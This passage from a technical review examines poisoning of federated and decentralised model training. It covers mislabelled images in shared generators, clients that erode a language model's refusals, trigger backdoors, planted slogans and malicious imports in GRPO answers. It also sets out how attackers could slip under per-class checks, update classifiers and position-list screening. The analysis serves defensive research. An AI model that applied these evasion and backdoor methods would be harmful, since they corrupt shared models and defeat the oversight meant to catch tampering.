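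The first-order term vanishes from the second lemma because mixing redistributes probability without changing the total. Suppose that 90% of twos look like twos and 10% look like threes, and the reverse for threes. Mixing 1% of threes into the twos lowers the first share from 90% to 89.2% and raises the second from 10% to 10.8%. These relative changes of −0.89% and +8% cancel exactly when weighted by 90% and 10%. The remaining KL divergence of 0.00034 comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Mixing in 2% gives 0.0013, nearly four times as much.

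Shah and Ghosh conclude that the attack does damage well before a defender can detect it, at least with scores that ignore labels. They add that an attacker can weaken the second-order signal further by drawing false images from several source classes.

However, the square law depends on the two classes overlapping. If no three could pass for a two, the poisoned generator would produce every real two $(1-\beta)$ times as often as before. The distance from the true class would then be $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is almost exactly $\beta$ for small $\beta$, so the damage and the signal would grow at the same rate.

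The square law requires the two classes to overlap considerably. *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (Nishiyama and Sason, 2020) gives the inequality $KL \le \ln(1+\chi^2)$, so if the KL divergence between the classes is 10, $\chi^2$ is at least 22,000. The second lemma's leading term would then be about 91 at $\beta = 0.091$, but Nishiyama and Sason's results also imply that no exact mixture can be more than $-\ln(1-\beta)$, or 0.095, from the true class. For classes that far apart, the square law could hold only when fewer than about one image in 10,000 has a false label.

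### What the measurements support

The experiments used 50 clients and varied the number of malicious ones from none to all. The malicious clients relabelled every three as a two on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, every three as an eight on MNIST, and every cat as a dog on CIFAR-10. The table gives the FEMNIST results. The "limits" are the largest distances that an exact mixture allows, which are $-\ln(1-\beta)$ from the true class and $-\ln\beta$ from the wrong one.

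| Malicious clients | Weight $r$ | $\beta$ | Distance from true class | Limit | Distance from wrong class | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 220.99 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.091 | 39.87 | 0.10 | 222.87 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.333 | 39.89 | 0.41 | 155.72 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 | 33.40 | 0.41 | 201.30 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.500 | 82.09 | 0.69 | 141.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 38.40 | 0.69 | 190.04 | 0.69 |
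| 50 | 5 | 0.833 | 79.82 | 1.79 | 108.68 | 0.18 |

The measured distances don't match the lemmas as closely as Shah and Ghosh suggest. The weakest attack raises the distance from the true class from 0.38 to 39.87. At 25 malicious clients it is still only 39.89, where a square law predicts a 13-fold increase. With fivefold weighting, the distance grows 2.4-fold between $\beta = 0.333$ and $\beta = 0.833$, where the square law predicts 6.25-fold. The lemmas cover only small $\beta$, so the slow growth at the top of the range doesn't contradict them. The early jump is harder to reconcile with them. At $\beta = 0.091$ the signal should be faint but is already large, and the distance from the wrong class, which should fall first, has not fallen. The pattern is the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

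$\beta$ also summarises the attack less well than the theory predicts. Ten malicious clients with fivefold weighting and fifty with normal weighting both give $\beta = 0.5$, but the distances from the true class differ by a factor of two.

The measured distances are also far above the limits. The 39.87, for example, is more than 400 times its limit. Something other than the mixing of classes must be producing most of them. One possible cause is how the researchers estimated KL divergence. They reduced each image to a list of features describing its edges, compared distances between nearest neighbours, and multiplied the average log-ratio of those distances by the number of features. With 1,000 features, neighbours 4% further away would add 39 to the estimate. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) warns that this kind of estimator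 is biased on finite samples, and that the bias typically grows with the number of features.

Two generators trained separately on clean data might differ by 4%. The starting value of 0.38 probably compares the clean generator with itself, because it is so low. Shah and Ghosh did not train a second clean generator as a control, so it is unclear how much of the jump comes from the false labels. The jump is encouraging, but it does not prove that a server with clean reference images could catch the attack. The server would first need to know how much this distance varies among honest models.

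The FID results are more useful, and they confirm Shah and Ghosh's claim that a score covering all classes misses the attack. With five malicious clients and fivefold weighting, the overall FID on FEMNIST rose only from 28.4 to 28.6, while the FID for the digit 2 alone rose from 31.7 to 47.2. On CIFAR-10, the overall FID rose from 52.6 to 52.9 and the FID for dogs from 58.4 to 84.1. Even when every client was malicious, the overall FID rose by only 6% to 10%.

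The growth of the target class's FID is closer to proportional, although they describe it as roughly quadratic. The twos' score rose by 15.5 points at $\beta = 0.333$ and by 33.1 at $\beta = 0.667$, so doubling the poison about doubled the increase. This is plausible when classes are distinct, because a few threes among the twos form a separate cluster and widen the spread of the features roughly in proportion to the number of threes.

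### Checking one class at a time

A server could use this by requesting images of each class and comparing them with clean examples of that class, which takes 62 comparisons on FEMNIST. Shah and Ghosh object that the attacker chooses the source and target classes, so the server would have to monitor $C(C-1)$ pairs among $C$ classes, or 3,782 on FEMNIST, and noise would obscure the signal. But the server doesn't need to know which class the false images came from to check whether they match the class it requested.

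More comparisons produce more false alarms, but a modestly higher threshold can offset them. If honest clients' scores followed a bell curve, a server checking one class could set its threshold 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for a false-alarm rate of 5%. To keep the same overall rate, it would need about 3.2 standard deviations with 62 classes and about 4.2 with all 3,782 pairs.

Per-class FID is the obvious choice of score. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) reports that splitting FID by class reveals which classes a model generates badly, including when some labels are wrong. However, *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) says this requires more than 2,048 clean images per class, which few hospitals could supply for a rare disease.

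With fewer images, the raw score means little. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) got an FID of 58.6 even when comparing 512 real photographs with other real photographs. A permutation test addresses this problem. The server mixes the reference images with the generated ones, splits them at random many times and checks whether the true split gives a higher score than nearly all the random ones. With 200 images in each set, the calibrated FID detected the loss of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes 93% of the time. That suggests a few hundred reference images per class could expose a large attack, though Chen did not test false labels.

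Chen also exploited FID's reliance on means and covariances by producing images of pure visual noise that matched the reference on both. The images scored 24.7, better than the real photographs. A malicious client would find this much harder through a shared generator, but a server that relies on FID alone can't rule it out.

A clean classifier gives a more direct check. The server requests 1,000 twos and counts how many the classifier labels as something else. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) used this check on an ordinary conditional GAN, trained in one place on MNIST with randomly changed labels.

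| Wrong labels in training | Generated digits that match the request |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 87.3% |
| 20% | 76.5% |
| 30% | 68.1% |

The errors rise roughly in proportion to the false labels, with no sign of quadratic growth. The check works less well when the generator or the classifier is poor. On CIFAR-10, only 75.1% of the images matched the requested label even with clean labels, so a few extra errors could easily go unnoticed.

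Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, reverse the test by training a classifier on generated images and testing it on real ones. This exposed badly generated classes that nobody had known about. It also measures how useful the generated data is for training, which users of synthetic data care about, but it may miss weak attacks because classifiers often tolerate a few wrong labels.

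A server without clean images could ask clients to test the model, as some defences for classifiers do. In Andreina, Marson and colleagues' *BaFFLe* (2020), randomly chosen clients test each new model on their own data and vote to reject it if its errors on any class change unusually. When data are skewed, however, relying on client feedback can exclude honest clients. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) found that judging clients by their reported accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 out of 20 when the data were severely skewed, even with no attacker. Adjusting for each client's mix of classes reduced this to zero, but detection was still limited when the data were severely skewed and attackers falsified their reports.

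It is also unclear how well robust aggregation would protect a conditional GAN, since Shah and Ghosh tested only plain averaging. Relabelling can produce updates of ordinary size, which distance-based rules have little basis for filtering out. Rahman and colleagues tested a classifier on moderately skewed data with 40% of clients flipping labels. The coordinate-wise median raised accuracy from 44% to 58%. Multi-Krum reached 61% on average, but its results varied widely between runs.

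### An attacker who stays below the threshold

Suppose the server uses a clean classifier and raises an alarm when the error rate for any class exceeds its normal level by some margin. An attacker who knows this can choose $\beta$ to stay just inside the margin. Solving the earlier formula for the attacker's settings gives $pr = \beta/\big(\alpha(1-\beta)\big)$. The table applies this to an attacker who controls 10% of the clients, assuming equally common classes and a generator that learns the mixture exactly.

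| Server's margin | What the attacker does | False images per 1,000 requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | Relabels 10% of source images | 10 |
| 5 points | Relabels 53% | 50 |
| 9.1 points | Relabels all of them | 91 |
| 20 points | Relabels all, with a weight of 2.5 | 200 |

The attacker can measure the effect of its false labels instead of relying on the formula, because its client receives the shared generator in each round. It can request some twos, count how many come out as threes, and relabel fewer images if the count gets too high.

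The remaining damage is therefore about equal to the margin, so a server that halves its margin halves the damage. Under a square law, halving the margin would cut the damage by only 30%. The difference matters for per-class FID, which nobody has measured at low poisoning strengths. If a server tolerated a 10% rise in the twos' FID on FEMNIST, an attacker could make about 7% of the twos false if the signal is proportional to $\beta$, and about 15% if it follows a square law.

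The smallest workable margin depends on how much honest models vary from round to round. Sampling error is a minor obstacle, because generating more images takes little compute. Even with 1,000 images and a normal error rate of 0.6%, a margin of 0.8 points would be more than three standard deviations. Changes in training and in the clients' data are likely to matter more. Shah and Ghosh did not train classifiers on the poisoned images, so their results don't show how much harm a 5% share of false images would do. The harm could be great if the false images were malignant lesions labelled as benign.

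Spreading the false images over several target classes would help this attacker. A malicious client that relabeled half its images in each class as the next class could make about 5% of every class false. Each class would pass a check with a margin slightly above 5 points, and the number of images per label would stay the same. Drawing the false images from several source classes would not help on its own, because the classifier counts every wrong image whatever its class.

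Andreina and colleagues tested an attacker that knew their check and tuned its update to pass the check on its own data. They still detected the attacker at a high rate because it did not have the honest clients' validation data. Keeping the reference images secret should similarly make it harder to design an update that fools a per-class check, but secrecy does little against an attacker that poisons less.

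An attacker could also leave the classes alone and corrupt the associations between features within them. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed which features occurred together in the training images but kept each feature's overall frequency the same. A GAN and a diffusion model both learned the false associations, and their FID stayed about the same. A poisoned generator of chest X-rays could, for example, tie pneumonia to one sex while producing the right number of men, women and pneumonia cases. A server could detect the false associations by checking how often each pair of features occurs together, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and the attacker may choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

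## Clients that undo the safety training of a shared language model

A client that mislabels its images still follows the training procedure and falsifies only its data. The same tactic works on language models, where a few clients can weaken the shared model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

In instruction tuning, developers teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of instructions and good answers. Some pairs combine a harmful request with a refusal, so the model learns what to refuse. The case for federated tuning is that good pairs are expensive to write and many organisations hold private ones.

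The clients usually train LoRA updates. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144 entries, or 1.6% of the original's 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins. Training follows the usual rounds, but the clients and the server exchange only $A$ and $B$.

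### Training on examples of compliance

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that malicious clients can undo a shared model's safety training simply by training on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They can take these pairs from public safety datasets, which include bad answers for contrast, or generate them with another language model. They don't enlarge their updates or need to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

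The main experiments used Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and each client held 500 examples. Three randomly chosen clients took part in each of the 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The model had only been pre-trained at the start, so it learned from those conversations to refuse harmful requests, and the attack was meant to counteract that learning.

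Ye and colleagues then tested the finished model on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had a second language model judge whether each answer was safe. The table shows the results with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data. DnC uses singular value decomposition to find and remove suspected attackers, and Residual gives less weight to clients whose values stray from the general trend.

| Server's rule | Safe answers, public harmful data | Safe answers, generated harmful data |
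|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 66% | 66% |
| Plain averaging | 26% | 11% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| Krum | 28% | 17% |
| DnC | 25% | 12% |
| FoolsGold | 25% | 12% |
| Residual | 24% | 10% |

The attack hardly changed how helpful the model was on ordinary questions. The model's MT-Bench score was 4.19 out of 10 without the attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with it, so the server would not detect the attack by testing only ordinary questions.

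None of the six robust rules came close to restoring safety. According to the paper's abstract, they improved it by at most 4 percentage points. This understates their effect a little, because DnC raised the score from 31% to 46% in one test with WildChat on a cruder measure that checks for stock refusal phrases.

The set-up also put these rules at a disadvantage. Only three clients took part in each round, fewer than Krum's guarantee requires. In about 18% of rounds, two or three of the clients would have been malicious, so a rule that favors the majority would have favored the attackers' updates.

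Another test gives better evidence that the attack is hard to spot. Ye and colleagues compared the updates of ten clients at once, six honest and four malicious, with five different datasets among them. The malicious updates did not form a separate group when compared by similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Most honest examples teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and the malicious examples teach it to do the same for questions it should refuse. Both push the weights towards answering, and the difference between them is small compared with the ordinary differences between clients.

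### Repairing the finished model

In Ye and colleagues' defence, the server doesn't try to find the attackers but trains the averaged LoRA matrices after the last round for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the model helpful. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the shared model write its own. In the last case, the server adds to each harmful request a reminder that the question is dangerous.

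The next table shows the results against the public harmful data.

| Repair | Safe answers, LMSYS-Chat | Safe answers, WildChat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no repair | 66% | 43% | 4.19 | 4.75 |
| None | 26% | 12% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Existing dataset | 44% | 18% | 4.11 | 4.85 |
| Examples from another model | 84% | 82% | 4.23 | 4.33 |
| Examples from the shared model | 73% | 58% | 3.73 | 4.39 |

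When the repair used examples from another model, the repaired model was safer than an unattacked one. The same repair raised the share of safe answers from an unattacked model trained on WildChat from 43% to 75%, though the model's helpfulness fell from 4.75 to 4.24. A server can therefore repair every model routinely, without first deciding whether an attack took place. The repair worked equally well in federations of 50 and 100 clients, and when added to any of the six robust rules.

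Ye and colleagues wrote the repair examples from the same harmful questions as the generated attack data. This overlap favors the method, because a real server wouldn't know the attacker's questions. But the repair did as well against the public data, so the overlap can't explain most of its success.

The repair comes after the last round, when malicious clients can no longer respond, so an adaptive attacker has to prepare for it in advance. The attacker could train the model to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a trigger. The server's examples would not include the trigger, so training on them might leave that behaviour in place. Earlier research on centrally trained models found that such behaviour can survive further fine-tuning, even when the trigger is as innocuous as a year. If the shared model writes its own examples for the repair, an attacker could also teach it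 to comply despite the reminder, so that the server trains on bad examples.

Ye and colleagues tested neither. They also measured safety only with direct requests, so it is unclear how a repaired model would respond to requests disguised to get around refusals.

### A classifier for LoRA updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on two newer models and reached a different conclusion about the updates. They found that a simple classifier can tell malicious LoRA updates from honest ones. It looks only at how the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer have changed, scales that change to a length of one to give a vector $x$, and computes

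$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and the classifier learns the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ from labelled examples. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' failure to see any groups. Suppose an update has 10,000 entries, and honest updates vary independently in each with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest updates will be about 141.4 apart. If a malicious update has an extra shift of length 5 in some fixed direction, it will be about 141.5 from an honest one, and no rule based on distance will detect the difference. But a classifier that has learned the direction can measure along it, where the malicious update is five standard deviations from the honest average.

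The classifier has to learn that direction from examples of both kinds. Tao and colleagues produced these examples by simulating the clients' training on different samples from the same four datasets they later used in their tests. Whoever runs a real server would have to guess what kind of harmful data the attackers will use.

Tao and colleagues built three versions of the defence. One, called client-level, scores a client's final update in each round, averages the scores over time and reduces the client's weight accordingly. Another, called step-level, scores each of the ten training steps within a round. Both become less accurate as training goes on, because the shared model changes and the updates become less like the examples the classifier was trained on. The researchers therefore keep each client's weight fixed after round 20.

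**Shadow-level** avoids the drift. Each client also trains a second set of LoRA matrices, always from the same starting point, and the server uses this set only for classification. If a share $\rho$ of the steps in this shadow copy looks malicious, the server multiplies the client's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$. One suspicious step in ten cuts the weight roughly in half, and five in ten cut it to less than 1% of its original value.

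The table shows the share of safe answers when honest clients train on LMSYS-Chat and malicious clients train on the public harmful data. For Qwen2.5-7B, Tao and colleagues tested the defence only with 30% malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | Llama3.1-8B, plain averaging | Llama3.1-8B, Shadow-level | Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging | Qwen2.5-7B, Shadow-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | – | 96% | – |
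| 20% | 21% | 77% | 67% | – |
| 30% | 15% | 77% | 44% | 97% |
| 40% | 7% | 75% | 40% | – |
| 50% | 8% | 75% | 24% | – |

Shadow-level caught more than 99% of the malicious updates on Llama and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the honest ones. It still worked when half the clients were malicious, which most robust rules can't do, because its classifier compares each client with the examples it was trained on rather than with the majority of clients. Protection with half the clients malicious was weaker when the honest data came from WildChat: 42% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 54% for an unattacked model. Training took only 3% longer, but each client needed twice as much graphics memory.

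The Qwen results also qualify Ye and colleagues' finding that standard rules fail, since how well the attack escapes detection depends partly on the model. Ye and colleagues tested only Llama2 and expected the conclusion to hold for other models. On Qwen, with generated harmful data, FLAME, a rule that combines clustering with clipping and noise, raised the share of safe answers from 31% to 69%. Against the public data, DnC reached 67%, compared with 58% for Step-level and 57% for Client-level.

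### Getting past the classifier

The most accurate version of Safe-FedLLM is also the easiest to cheat, because the client trains the shadow copy and the server never adds that copy to the shared model. A malicious client could train the shadow copy on harmless conversations and its real update on harmful ones. The near-perfect detection rates apply to attackers who train the shadow copy as the defence requires.

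Client-level is harder to fool in this way because it scores the update the server will actually use. But its weights are fixed after round 20 of 100, so a client that behaves well until then can attack for the remaining 80 rounds without losing its good record. The classifier also uses only the first layer, which an attacker could leave almost unchanged.

An attacker who knows the classifier could also make the update itself look honest by adding the classifier's score to its training loss, as in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. A linear classifier measures an update along a single direction, and the first layer's $B$ matrices have tens of thousands of entries, so the attacker would have many other directions to use. Nobody can tell from the mathematics how much harm those other directions allow. If the shift that makes the model comply lies mostly along the direction the classifier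 measures, hiding it would also remove most of the attack.

Keeping the classifier secret would help, but perhaps not much. An attacker with similar data could train a substitute, and Tao and colleagues' method makes this easier because it requires every client to start from the same LoRA matrices as the classifier's training examples. A server can't switch to a classifier trained for another model, because each model produces its own pattern of updates.

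Tao and colleagues tested none of these attackers. Their malicious clients were static, like those in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

### Filtering harmful data before training

Harmful examples can also enter federated training when no client is malicious, because people's phones hold insults, threats and dangerous instructions that their owners never meant as training data. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that runs on each device and changes such examples before training begins.

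The filter is MobileBERT, a classifier with 25 million parameters, small enough for a phone. It was trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. If the filter classifies a request as unsafe, the device turns the example into one that trains the model to refuse, rather than discarding it.

The clients train on preferences, each consisting of a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

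$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. Training makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely. For a flagged request, the device puts a standard refusal in the preferred place and the original harmful answer in the rejected place.

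Zhu and colleagues tested a data filter on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten clients took part, and about 40% of the training data was harmful. The original model complied with 10.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Training on the unfiltered data raised this rate to 30.8%, and the filter reduced it to 14.0%.

Discarding the flagged examples gave 25.6%, not much better than leaving them in. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training to refuse. However, the filter presumably misses some harmful examples, and the added refusals could offset those, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers do not report how many harmful examples the filter missed.

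The filter helped less against an automated attack that keeps rewording its request, which still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 67% on the original model and 77% on the one trained without the filter. The filter also prevented only some of the damage to the model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8% after training on harmless data, 38.9% with the filter and 33.9% without it.

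FedDetox assumes that clients don't know their data is harmful and are willing to clean it. A malicious client can switch the filter off, and the server cannot detect this. The defence therefore gives no protection against the attackers in Ye and colleagues' study unless trusted hardware forces every client to run the filter, as Jin and Li assumed for hospitals. Even then, the filter checks only the request, so an innocent-looking question with a harmful answer would get through. An outsider who supplies data to honest clients could exploit the same gap. Zhu and colleagues tested neither kind of attacker.

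### Finding poisoned samples spread among honest clients

In Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *ProtegoFed* (2026), the attacker is an outside data supplier. Organisations that train language models often collect examples from users or third parties, and a malicious user can slip poisoned examples into many clients' data at once. In the main experiments, 10% of each of 25 honest clients' samples were poisoned. The poisoned samples taught the model to add a misleading message with a malicious link whenever a question contained a trigger.

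Comparing the clients does not help here because they are all equally poisoned. On one set of questions, the backdoor worked 98% of the time under plain averaging and 97% under Krum or the median.

ProtegoFed looks at samples instead of clients. Before training starts, each client does the following:

1. It computes the gradient that each of its samples produces in the $B$ matrix of the model's last layer.
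2. It applies a cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in the gradient from fine ones.
3. It groups similar samples, takes the largest group as the clean one and sends the centre of that group to the server.

The server groups the centres in the same way and returns the centre of the largest group. Each client then sorts its samples again and keeps those in the same group as the server's centre. Without this second step, clients whose own data is mostly poisoned would keep the wrong group.

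The method works because a backdoor is simpler to learn than ordinary training data. It maps many different questions to one output, while each clean sample has its own answer. Learning this simpler mapping recognisably changes the broad patterns in the gradient.

In the main tests, ProtegoFed detected between 92% and 100% of the poisoned samples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Results were nearly as good when the poison was unevenly distributed. On entirely clean data, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The procedure ran only once and took about 13 seconds.

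Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence. ProtegoFed looks for many questions that lead to one output, so their attacker linked the same trigger to four different outputs. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked just 0.75% of the time even with no defence, and 0.05% of the time with it. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker can't both evade the filter and plant a working backdoor, because the simplicity that makes a backdoor easy to learn also makes it easy to detect. That may be right, but one unsuccessful attack is weak evidence for it.

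The samples in Ye and colleagues' attack are a more serious challenge to the idea. They have no trigger, and each harmful request has its own answer, much like clean data. ProtegoFed might not detect them, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it on them.

Zhao and colleagues went beyond their own assumptions by adding malicious clients, up to 40% of the total, that skipped the filter and sent the server the centre of their poisoned samples. The honest clients still found more than 99% of the poison in their own data. To deal with the malicious clients' updates, Zhao and colleagues added a server-side filter called FreqFed. An on-device filter only constrains clients that choose to run it, so it needs to be paired with a defence that doesn't depend on their cooperation.

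### Vetting clients whose updates are hidden

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so Safe-FedLLM and most robust aggregation rules cannot be used with it. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) offers a way to screen clients when updates are hidden this way.

Before the sum is computed, each client tells the server which entries of its LoRA update changed most, but not by how much or in which direction. If each client sends a list of $K$ positions, the server compares clients $i$ and $j$ by the overlap of their lists:

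$$\text{overlap}_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{K}$$

Clients that plant the same backdoor should change entries in many of the same positions. In one example with nine attackers among 30 clients, any two attackers shared between 28% and 41% of their positions. Two honest clients shared between 24% and 33%, and an attacker and an honest client between 20% and 29%. The server sorts the clients into groups and excludes from the secure sum any group whose members are unusually similar, except the largest group, which it treats as honest.

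Dogani and colleagues tested this mainly with 30 clients, six of them attackers who each poisoned 5% of their samples. IndexGuard classified 98% to 100% of the clients correctly across several kinds of trigger, including two that made a chatbot produce toxic answers. Excluding the attackers also removed their clean data, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 89.5% on one task and from 69.0% to 65.1% on another.

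Like FoolsGold, the rule may miss a lone attacker, because a group's closeness is defined only for two or more clients. Attackers could also use different triggers to look less alike, but this makes the attack less successful. Three attackers with the same trigger reached a success rate of almost 99% within nine rounds, while three with different triggers averaged 33% after ten.

An easier trick is to lie about the positions. Dogani and colleagues tested an attacker that trains on poisoned data but replaces part of its list with positions typical of clean training. Where the poisoned and clean lists differ, the attacker takes a share $b$ of the positions from its real, poisoned list. An AUC of 0.5 means that the server detects the attacker no better than chance.

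| $b$ | Backdoor success after ten rounds, no filter | Clients classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 71% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 76% | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 78% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 97% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 100% | 1.00 |

At $b = 0.1$ the detector performs close to chance. If six of the 30 clients were malicious, as in the main tests, a server that flagged no clients would have classified 80% of them correctly.

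Dogani and colleagues read the table as a trade-off, in which the attacker can't be both hard to detect and highly effective. But a backdoor that works 55% of the time after ten rounds is still serious. It also isn't clear why the success rate falls with $b$, because the attack, as they describe it, changes only the list that the client reports, which shouldn't affect the model. If the real updates stayed the same, a more careful attacker could get the low detection rate and keep the full-strength backdoor. They also measured success with no filter running, so the table doesn't show how much of the attack would have survived IndexGuard's partial detection.

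To prevent clients from lying, they propose that each client attach a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that lets the server verify that the list matches the client's hidden update without seeing the update. In a prototype, producing a proof took about 4 seconds and checking it took 0.9 seconds. But the prototype handled only 32 private values, while the LoRA updates in Tao and colleagues' tests on Llama had 3.4 million.

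A proof would also not prevent the harder kind of disguise, in which the attacker shapes the update itself so that its largest changes fall where an honest client's would, because the list would then be true and the proof valid. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who deliberately spread out their changes could weaken the method, and leave such attackers to future work.

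## Poisoned answers in decentralised reinforcement learning

The clients described so far send weights or gradients, but some newer projects train language models by exchanging text. Independent machines answer maths or programming questions and share the answers over the internet, and each machine trains its own copy of the model on all of them. Krum and the median don't help here because they filter updates, and these machines send none. To poison the training, an attacker only has to submit correct answers with extra text in them.

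These projects typically use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a simple rule scores them, usually giving 1 to a correct, properly formatted answer and 0 to any other. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

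$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 3 of 12 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a slogan at the start of a correct answer also gets +1.73.

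*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because it uses no human preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. But this robustness assumes that one trusted organisation generates all the answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) presents the first attacks on decentralised GRPO, where strangers generate some of the answers.

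### Who writes which answers

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In the horizontal version, all machines answer the same questions, and each writes part of every group of answers. In the vertical version, each machine picks its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each. Their main tests used four machines, one of them malicious, with 32 questions per round and 12 answers per question. In each round, the attacker therefore wrote 3 of the 12 answers to every question in the horizontal version, or all 12 answers to 8 of the questions in the vertical version.

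A horizontal attack works best early in training, when the honest models get most questions wrong. If the attacker's three answers are the only correct ones, each gets a reward of +1.73. Once the honest models get six of their nine answers right, each correct answer gets only +0.58, and most of that reward goes to clean text.

A vertical attacker controls the wrong answers too. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The total advantage of the correct answers, divided by the group size, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. The attacker's best plan is therefore to poison half the group and fill the rest with gibberish that earns no reward. Poisoning a fifth of the group gives 80% of the maximum effect.

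The experiments showed the same difference between the two versions. When the malicious share was very low, horizontal attacks failed but the vertical attack lost little of its strength.

### Four attacks

Blagoev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds and measured how often the honest machines' models produced the planted behaviour.

| Attack | What the attacker submits | Division of work | Effect on honest models |
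|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Correct solutions that open with "All hail to the thief" | Horizontal | Nearly 100% of answers within about 40 rounds |
| False arithmetic | Solutions in which 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Planted import | Working programs that load the attacker's code library | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Length | The longest of 80 answers that earned the top reward | Vertical | Answers more than twice as long |

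In the false-arithmetic attack, the attacker writes that two $2 cartons cost $5 in total, then continues as if the total were $4, so the final answer is correct and earns the full reward. The honest models learned the false sum but did not always learn to return to the correct total, and their accuracy fell sharply on unseen questions that involved 2 + 2. Part of the gap between 90% and 100% comes from models that got the sum wrong in another way, such as 2 + 2 = 3.

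The planted import worked less often because the models could solve many problems without the library's four arithmetic functions. Sometimes they called functions that the library didn't contain. This attack could still do the most damage in practice, because the attacker can publish a harmless library, wait until people are using the trained model, and then add malicious code to it.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested several conditions that might have stopped the attacks:

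- Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help. The attacker generated several solutions to each question and assumed that the most common result was right.
- Nonsense spread as easily as the slogan. The attacker could get honest models to start every sentence with "Gleeb Glorp Glub".
- Models with 3 billion parameters were also vulnerable, though most attacks took longer to succeed.
- A penalty for drifting away from the original model gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

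### Checking how likely each token was

One of the two defences that Blagoev and colleagues propose requires every machine to hold the same model. A machine that receives an answer runs it through its own copy in a single pass to compute each token's probability. Honest machines sample only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, so any token outside those 50 shows that the answer wasn't sampled from the model in the agreed way.

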